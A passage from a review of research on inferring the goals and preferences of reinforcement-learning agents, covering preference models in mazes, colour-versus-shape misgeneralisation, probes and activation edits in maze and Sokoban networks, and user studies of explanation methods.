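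A single ranking therefore describes each agent's choices fairly well. Training didn't require this, because no agent had ever had to choose between two rewarded objects. But the scores don't explain the choices, since an agent that detected some objects more reliably than others could produce equally consistent scores.

### Shape, colour and earlier goals

To measure how much an agent favoured a feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with that feature. Shape usually had more influence than colour. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, favoured crosses much more than red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

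Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a cross of another colour still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern, and much of what they pursued could not be inferred from their most recent goal alone.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and weakened the effect of the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross favoured red more strongly, but valued crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

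### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their model describes an agent with ten *latent variables* (quantities inferred from behaviour), whereas the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

Let $\phi$ be a list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. Let $w$ be the ten latent variables. A matrix $S$, which is the same for all agents, represents how readily each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is

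$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are proportional to $e^{v_A}$, $e^{v_B}$ and 1.

The model simulates each stage of training by changing $w$ in small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching the current goal. The function $h$ measures how uncertain the outcome is, and $\tau$ sets how much that counts. Without this term, the goal's value would keep growing for ever. With it, the slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1-\tau v$, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is about 0.70, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time.

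For training without a distractor, this endpoint has an exact formula:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of $1/\tau$. The rest of the formula divides the necessary change among the latent variables. Geometrically, the formula is a *projection*, because it moves $w$ to the nearest point where the goal has the required value.

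A simplified example reproduces several of the experimental findings. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn and affects no other feature. Training on a red diamond must raise its value from 0 to 1, so red and diamond get 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross share the missing 0.5 equally, so each gains 0.25.

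| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red cross, the diamond keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and the cross gets only half the value it would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order swaps the values of cross and diamond. In the second row, the old goal is worth 1.25 and the current goal only 1, so the agent would slightly favour the goal it is no longer rewarded for.

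The fitted matrix also shows differences between features. Starting from zero, it assigns 67% of a red cross's value to the cross shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's value to the diamond shape. This matches the behaviour of the two agents described above: one favoured crosses over red objects, and the other favoured red objects over diamonds.

#### Tests on other kinds of training

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones, and also tested each on kinds of training that it had not been fitted to. The table shows the average prediction error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are exactly right:

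| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model did best in every test. It predicted the preferences of two-stage agents fairly well, even though its settings came only from agents with one stage of training. It could still improve, since scores fitted to each agent's own choices would have an error of 0.092.

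Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages barely changes them when the model is fitted to all agents. Order therefore seems to explain only a small part of the variation. This is partly expected because many agents had one stage of training or two goals with nothing in common. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not fully capture the effect of order. Order made a larger difference when they fitted the model to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage ones.

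Some of the model's success comes from predicting whether an agent will reach either object. When the researchers left out the possibility of reaching neither and compared only the two objects, the model's accuracy at predicting the more frequent choice fell from 87.7% to 79.0%.

The study used one type of environment, one learning algorithm (PPO) and one network design, with at most two stages of training. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, an assumption that suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as building a shelter. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. This argument is reasonable for averages over many agents, but much less so for a single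 agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond.

### When only the random seed differs

Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the opposite preference, for colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

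Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Their first agent also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed. Most of them strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, though they could still navigate the maze.

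When the researchers offered a green line instead of a red one, many of the agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. An observer who tested only one of the agents that preferred the line would probably conclude that it preferred shape to colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek offer a simpler explanation, that what looks like a preference for shape may be a preference for one colour channel. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one, and chance determines which. An agent that relies on green will see a green line as similar to its goal, while one that relies on red will not.

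To test this, they trained new agents on black backgrounds and compared each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. One preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. This is good evidence that colour channels matter, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

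Rare preferences are easy to miss when few agents are trained. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young trained one agent for each training history, so each agent could be typical of its history or an exception. Only retraining with other seeds would show which.

### Preference or ability?

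An agent that reaches goal A more often than goal B may favour A, or it may be better at reaching A. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why these possibilities are hard to separate, at least in agents that plan by choosing targets. To decide whether a target is worth pursuing, such an agent has to judge whether and how it can get there, so a mistake about what it can reach may lead it to choose the wrong goal.

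The yellow gem experiment had a problem of this kind. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20% of the time. Suppose that an agent has no preference and heads for whatever it can see, and that the visibility of each object is independent of the other:

- Both objects are visible in 40% of mazes, and the agent chooses each half of the time.
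- Only the gem is visible in 40% of mazes, and the agent goes to it.
- Only the line is visible in 10% of mazes, and the agent goes to it.
- Neither is visible in 10% of mazes, and the agent wanders until it reaches one by chance, with equal odds.

This agent would reach the gem first 65% of the time without favouring it. On these assumptions, visibility could explain much, but not all, of the 89%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both were always visible and still found the preference.

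#### Controls for ability

The researchers also removed dead ends from the mazes, so that neither object could block the only route to the other. They measured ability by the number of steps agents took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a typical trained agent and about 96 for a random one. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. Without this baseline, an observer might take the other 20% as evidence of some interest in the second object.

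Three further controls would help in most tests of this sort. Researchers can test each goal alone, place both goals at equal walking distances from the agent, and count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither. As an example, suppose they give three hypothetical Crafter agents an iron pickaxe and put each agent midway between a tree and a diamond:

| Agent | Gets wood when alone | Gets diamond when alone | Both present: wood first | Both present: diamond first | Both present: neither |
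|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 30% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 20% | 18% | 62% |

Agent 1 can get both the wood and the diamond and usually goes for the diamond first, which is good evidence of a preference. Agent 2 usually gets wood but rarely gets the diamond, even when the diamond is the only option. It may be unable to mine diamonds or have no tendency to pursue them, and these results don't show which. If the agent accepts instructions, telling it to get the diamond could help distinguish these explanations.

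Agent 3 can reach either goal alone but usually reaches neither when both are present, so the second goal evidently disrupts its behaviour. A ranking based only on the 38% of episodes in which it reached a goal would suggest almost no preference and leave out this disruption, which is the most important result.

Even Agent 1's result needs careful interpretation, because the agent can still collect wood after collecting the diamond. It might go to the diamond first only because that route is better. Brown and Young's mazes avoid this problem because reaching one object ends the episode. In Crafter, the researchers could move the diamond farther away to see how long a detour the agent would still make for it.

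Brown and Young counted the episodes in which an agent reached neither object. They placed objects at random, which tends to even out differences in distance over 100 episodes, but they don't report testing each object alone or at equal distances. Such tests matter most for features such as black, since low scores for black objects could mean that the agents had trouble distinguishing them from the walls.

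#### A formal test of goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to separate a wrong goal from a loss of ability. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ (here a sequence of states and actions, not the constant in Brown and Young's model). One is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule $d$ that links observations to actions:

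$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ give how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent gets a low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is generally higher than $p_{\text{device}}$.

They tried this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the behaviour was goal-directed for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths to represent each kind of failure, so the paths were much easier to classify than a trained agent's behaviour might be. The SYMPOL agent that followed walls and then got stuck, for instance, would be harder to classify.

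The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, because it has to cover a vast number of possible goals and rules. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low a reward has to be to count as low.

### What behaviour can reveal about rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Usually, many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, describe two reasons for this.

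Some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy the same. This is mostly harmless for a preference ranking, because the order of the goals doesn't change. Brown and Young's scores have a similar property, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Setting the score for reaching no goal to zero gives the scores of different agents a common reference point.

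The other reason is more serious. Two reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in every situation that researchers have observed and to different behaviour elsewhere. More recordings from the same environment can't separate them, but a well-chosen new environment can. The permeable wall in CoinRun was such an environment, and it counted against "reach the wall". It left other possibilities open, such as "get as far as possible from the start", because the agent always starts on the left. Testing two goals together narrows down the possible explanations, but it can't rule out every alternative. (Some researchers have instead edited the activations inside a maze-solving network, an approach covered in the next section.)

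#### Separating goals from beliefs

Choices also depend on what the agent expects to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study this in people who compare short recordings of behaviour to teach an AI system what they want. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and must choose between two partial routes. Route A is one step to the left, and route B is two steps towards the treasure.

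Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1. After route B, the treasure is four steps away, so the total penalty is 6. After route A, it is seven steps away, so the total is 8. Someone who knows this will choose B. But someone with the same goal who wrongly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge might expect only one more step after route A, for a total of 2, and choose A.

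An observer who considered only the cost of the steps shown would expect everyone to choose A. An observer who assumed that people's beliefs were correct would conclude that the person who chose A wanted something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead give each partial route the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step shown and $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow from the final state, whether or not that estimate is right. They prove that, under certain conditions, any pair of $r$ and $V$ that accounts for all of a person's choices between partial routes has an $r$ that correctly represents the person's goals. The beliefs don't have to be true, because errors in them go into $V$.

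However, the result requires a complete set of preferences between partial routes of any length, and the person must judge all the routes using consistent expectations about the future. A trained policy might not evaluate its options this way, and a test with two objects in a maze provides only a small part of the necessary data.

The keys-and-chests agent may have collected more keys than it needed because it valued keys for their own sake, or because it valued only chests but acted as though keys would be scarce, as they had been throughout training. Its attempts to reach the keys in the inventory display are some evidence that it valued keys themselves, since it already had those keys and there were still chests to open. A more direct test would be a maze with keys and no chests, where an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have no reason to collect any.

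## Probes and interventions inside the network

When an agent's behaviour has several possible explanations, as with the keys-and-chests agent, researchers can also look inside its network. To turn an observation into an action, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can try to read information from these numbers, and can also change them to see whether the agent behaves differently.

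### What a linear probe shows

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose they want to know whether a Crafter agent's network registers a diamond in view. They record the activations in thousands of states, label each state "diamond" or "no diamond", and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's adjustable numbers, and $g$ turns the result into probabilities. Researchers then test the probe on new states.

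High probe accuracy shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the agent uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that later parts of the network may ignore it. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the property, such as being in a cave, rather than the property itself.

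Researchers can train a second probe on randomly assigned labels to help show how much of the first probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself. If the first probe is right 75% of the time and the second 70%, most of the first result may reflect the probe's ability to fit almost any labels. Low accuracy is inconclusive too, since the network could encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

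### How changing activations tests use

One test of use is to remove the information. If $w$ is the direction along which the probe reads a property, researchers replace the activations $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

If the activations are $(3,4)$ and a probe reads only the first number, removing the information it reads leaves $(0,4)$. If the agent then stops heading for diamonds, the removed information probably contributed to that behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't change, the agent may still have been using the information, because the network could hold a second copy elsewhere.

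Another test is *patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one situation into another. They can also add a direction to the activations to make the network act as though some property were present. Every edit has to be selective, changing the targeted information without broadly corrupting the rest, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses. If an agent stops collecting diamonds because the edit has left it unable to walk, researchers learn nothing about how it prioritizes diamonds. Random edits of the same size are therefore a useful comparison.

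### The next achievement in Crafter

In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) probed a PPO agent that had trained in Crafter for one million steps. They checked whether its network contained information about which of the 22 achievements would come next. They trained the probe on 50,000 states and tested it on 10,000 others.

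The probe was right 44.9% of the time, where picking evenly among the achievements would be right 4.5% of the time. But the median probability that it gave to the correct achievement was only 0.240. (A probe can be right with low confidence, because the correct answer only has to score higher than each of the other 21.)

Even 4.5% is a lenient baseline. The agent's image includes its inventory, and the technology tree rules out many next steps, so a classifier that used only the inventory might do quite well. Moon and colleagues don't report results for one.

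They then changed the training to strengthen this information. Their method, *achievement distillation*, periodically adjusts the part of the network that processes the image. It represents an achievement by how the network's output changes when the agent unlocks it. For each achievement, it takes one moment that led up to it and another random moment from the same episode, and minimises

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{p/\lambda}}{e^{p/\lambda} + e^{n/\lambda}}$$

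where $p$ is the similarity between the achievement and the moment that led up to it, $n$ is its similarity to the random moment, and $\lambda$ is a constant. Minimising $L$ makes the network represent a moment more like the achievement that follows it. The method also matches up the same achievements across different episodes, and it gives the policy a memory of the last achievement.

With all three parts, the probe's accuracy rose to 73.6% and its median confidence to 0.752. The agent's Crafter score rose from 15.60 to 21.79, and the first part alone raised it to 19.02. Training the network to predict the next achievement made the agent better at the game, which is some evidence that the information is useful. But the extra training may have improved the network in other ways, and Moon and colleagues didn't edit any activations to test this.

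A bigger problem with reading the probe's prediction as the agent's priority is that the episodes came from a separate expert agent, and the labels recorded what the expert unlocked next. If the expert planted saplings early and the probed agent never did, the probe could still learn to predict "place a plant". The expert had also trained with achievement distillation, which may have made its behaviour easier to predict from the network of another agent trained the same way. The study shows that the networks contain information about a sensible next step. To find the probed agent's own next step, researchers would have to label that agent's episodes.

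### Cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

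Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the split, or far from the split in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one.

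The effect of straight-line distance is interesting because this distance should hardly matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. One suggested explanation is that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. This part of the result is less secure, because of 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, three showed no effect of straight-line distance from the split and one showed the opposite effect.

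#### Eleven channels

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the split changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same position, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

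They also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect by computing the geometric mean of the agent's step probabilities along the direct path to each target square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a mean of 0.647 gives about a 1.3% chance of walking the whole path without a detour, but an agent that makes a detour may still arrive, so these figures are not success rates. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

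#### Changing a goal or hiding it

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

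If these vectors simply controlled how much the agent favours each goal, adding and subtracting them would have opposite effects. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may change what the network detects without changing the agent's preferences. Mini and colleagues suspect that the corner vector raises the priority of the corner. But they made that vector by comparing the maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the corner, so it may also change what the network detects about the layout.

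The study is good evidence that the network represents the location of one of its goals and uses this to choose actions. It provides less evidence about how the network weighs the cheese against the corner, which is what would count as a priority.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning program. Its network passes information through three layers three times before each move.

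Probes were trained to predict, for each square of the eight-by-eight board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels came from the same agent's later moves. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed these directions. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

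Bush and colleagues could then watch the plans form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one or assigned a box to another target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

#### Forcing a longer route

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates in percent, with random directions as a comparison:

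| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is much stronger evidence of use than the probes alone. The random directions are an important comparison because they sometimes worked too, with widely varying success rates. The 200 levels used for each type of edit were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

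#### Information that is there but idle

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the internals of another Sokoban network with the same basic design. They tried to make it take a different action on 10,000 moves from ordinary games. Editing along a probe's direction succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movements, but only 20.7% of the time for the agent's own movements. Editing the channels that directly carry the agent's movements increased the success rate for those movements to 53.2%.

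They explain that these channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moves with and without pushing. Bush and colleagues had edited the agent's route in levels designed to let it choose where to walk. The same information can therefore affect behaviour in one situation and have no effect in another. The gap between 20.7% and 53.2% also suggests that the best direction for reading information isn't always the best one for changing it.

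Taufeeque and colleagues also found that when two pieces of a plan are incompatible, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, some channels store the later move until the first box has passed.

Both are orderings in a loose sense, and both affect what the agent does. But they order the moves for only one puzzle, and the network computes a new plan for the next. Every box has to reach a target, so the agent may move one box first simply because it was in the way.

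### Places that resemble the goal

Representations can also determine where an agent explores. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines why an agent explores efficiently under a method that gives it one goal and no reward.

The method learns a list of numbers $\psi(s)$ for each state $s$, and another, $\phi(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in a state. Training makes $\phi(s,a)$ similar to the $\psi$ of states that tend to follow. To reach a goal $g$, the agent picks actions with probability

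$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto e^{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how random the choices are. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, if $\phi(s,a)$ equals the average $\psi$ of the states that follow, the agent acts as though each state paid a reward of $\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$, its similarity to the goal.

At first all states have nearly the same representation, so every state resembles the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes their representations less similar to the goal's. Suppose the softmax temperature $\tau$ is 0.25 and the agent can enter one of two rooms, with similarity scores of 0.8 and 0.3. It picks the first room 88% of the time. If fruitless visits lower that room's score to 0.2, the agent picks it only 40% of the time. Once the agent reaches the goal, similarity rises along the successful path, and the agent starts to repeat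 it.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by editing the representations in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often and often detoured to the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found other routes.

This comes closer to an internal ranking than anything in the maze or Sokoban networks, because every place has a score and the scores drive behaviour. But the scores rank places by their resemblance to one goal, and the order changes as the agent explores. A high score can mean either that the agent hasn't ruled a place out or that the place lies on a known path to the goal. The method also makes the agent choose by similarity, so these results don't show that an ordinary reward-trained agent would develop such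 scores.

### Craftax and Minecraft

As of late 2026, few published studies seem to edit the activations of agents in Craftax, Minecraft or similar worlds. Researchers use probes on other kinds of agent. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), for example, fits them to robot-control networks that take camera images and written instructions as input.

The closest work in Craftax-Classic is by Naderi and colleagues, who edited the agent's observations and recorded how its critic's estimate changed. In one test, they removed the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both from the observation in 3,483 states where the agent was about to mine its first diamond of the episode. In 95.61% of these states, the estimate was highest with both present, so the critic doesn't respond to the diamond alone. Such edits show what the estimate depends on, but not how the network computes it or whether the policy has learned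 the same thing.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked at activations in a foraging game built on Craftax. From the network's memory, they could decode where the agent had been and where it would be, up to 50 to 100 steps away, better than a simple baseline. Accuracy fell to the level of the baseline if they hadn't also trained the network to report its position. The result is evidence of memory and perhaps planning, but they don't report editing the memory to see whether the agent went somewhere else.

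### Does a single ranking exist inside the network?

A probable next achievement, a goal that depends on the maze, and a plan for one puzzle are different things, and none of them ranks all of an agent's skills. There may be a full ranking that researchers haven't found yet, or the network may not contain one.

Training doesn't require an agent to have a fixed ranking of skills. A policy only has to produce good actions for the observations it receives. "Drink if thirsty, otherwise collect wood" is a good rule, and it doesn't put water and wood in a fixed order. An agent that takes its task as an input has even less need of a ranking, because something else decides which task comes first.

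The critic that Naderi and colleagues studied seems to value water in this way. They measured how much visible water added to the estimate $V$ at different levels of health $h$ and internal water $r$:

$$\Delta(h,r) = V(h,r,\text{water}) - V(h,r,\text{no water})$$

In 98.47% of states, with health at 2 out of 9, water added more to the estimate when the agent's internal water supply was empty than when it was full. In 82.25% of states, water added the most when both health and supply were low, and the figure for food was similar. Averaging over all these conditions would give water a single rank, but that rank would depend on how often the agent was thirsty in the sample and could be wrong for most individual moments.

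Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the agent in the foraging game favoured food sites where it had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows.

Still, a choice that changes with context doesn't rule out fixed values. Suppose the maze agent valued the corner at 1.5 and the cheese at 1, and each step reduced a goal's value by 10%. A corner 10 steps away would be worth about 0.52, so the agent would choose cheese 3 steps away, worth 0.73, but would go to the corner if the cheese were 12 steps away and worth only 0.28. The agent would appear to switch goals even though its underlying ranking never changed. The effect of straight-line distance counts against this simple version, but the agent could still have fixed values.

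Consistent choices, like those Brown and Young found, don't show that a network stores a ranking either. The network could produce them by adding up its responses to colours and shapes.

Better evidence would be a separate quantity for each goal that researchers could turn up or down. If they found one for diamonds in a Crafter agent, raising it should make the agent choose diamonds more often over wood, water and iron, and lowering it should do the opposite. The edit should not change the agent's ability to mine a diamond when nothing else is available, and a probe should still find the diamond in the same place. The cheese vector would fail this test because it worked in only one direction and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the edit made the agent favour diamonds over wood but not over water, researchers would have found something that affects certain choices, but not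 a ranking of the agent's goals.

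## Whether people can read the priorities

The methods in the earlier sections each produce something for a person to read, such as a chart, a log or a program. To test whether people read it correctly, researchers need questions with known answers. They can train several agents in the same game with different rewards, show people an explanation of one agent, and ask what that agent is trying to do. Someone who can't read the explanation should do no better than chance.

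### Naming an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used this test to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward:

- *eat dots*: 1 for each dot;
- *eat energy pills and ghosts*: 1 for each pill and each ghost;
- *survive*: 0.5 for each time step alive;
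- *lose a life*: −0.5 for each time step alive.

The last goal makes no sense for a human player. The researchers included it to see whether people could recognise behaviour they would consider irrational.

One hundred participants recruited online each answered four questions per kind of explanation. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant picked one of the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5 for how easy it made the task and how well they understood the agent's goal.

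| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least 3 of 4 right | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Chart and text giving the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map, which highlights what most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

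About 5 in 100 guessers would get at least three right, which is how many participants did so with the saliency maps.

Only the video worked for all four goals. With the chart of expected rewards, participants recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants just had to notice the minus sign. With the sentence about the next action, participants did well only on the surviving agent, at 46.5%. Some of that score was luck, because they answered "survive" 36% of the time overall. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

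The video may have succeeded simply because participants could recognise the goal by watching the agent play. No group watched ordinary recordings, so the study doesn't show that picking a similar moment from training adds anything. Participants also had trouble distinguishing goals that lead to similar play. They were right about the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, and often thought it was after energy pills and ghosts.

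The researchers also counted the goal they had rewarded as the correct answer, but agents can learn a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If the dot-eating agent had come to favour energy pills, a participant who noticed this would have lost a point. Towers and colleagues trained the agents to play in clearly different ways, but they acknowledge that the agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly.

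### Confidence was a poor guide

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. For the video, they were right in 31% of the answers they felt unconfident about and 60% of those they felt very confident about, so their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. For the sentence about the next action, they felt confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right.

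The ratings of ease and understanding didn't match accuracy either. Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the sentence led to about half as many correct answers. They gave the chart of expected rewards the lowest ratings, but it came second in accuracy.

Some weaknesses in the study could have lowered the scores. Several participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. Four questions per explanation is also very few for judging any one person. Towers and colleagues say they would now ask more questions and describe the explanations better.

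### Ranking pairs of rewards

Earlier studies asked about preferences more directly. Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition, which shows how much of each reward an agent expects, in a driving game called Highway and in Pacman. In Highway, agents earned different amounts for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said whether the agent prioritised the first, the second or neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. After exclusions, 127 participants remained for Highway and 159 for Pacman.

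The researchers showed reward bars to some participants but not others. They chose the scenes either with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of action matters most, or at random from play.

The bars improved accuracy in both games. The selected scenes helped only in Pacman, and only for participants without bars. Overall, participants who had the bars did no better with selected scenes than with random ones. The combination may have helped when two rewards were close. One Highway agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants judged this pair correctly at the following rates:

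| Scenes | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Selected | 26% | 55% |

Without the bars, people did worse than guessers. Even with both aids, almost half of them got this pair wrong.

The bars had two advantages in this study. Participants with bars saw still images, while the others saw short videos, so the comparison also includes any effect of the format. In Pacman, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' value estimates, which the bars display. The result is good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that people can tell from them what the agent will pursue. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method may have suited the task too well.

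### Showing what would have happened otherwise

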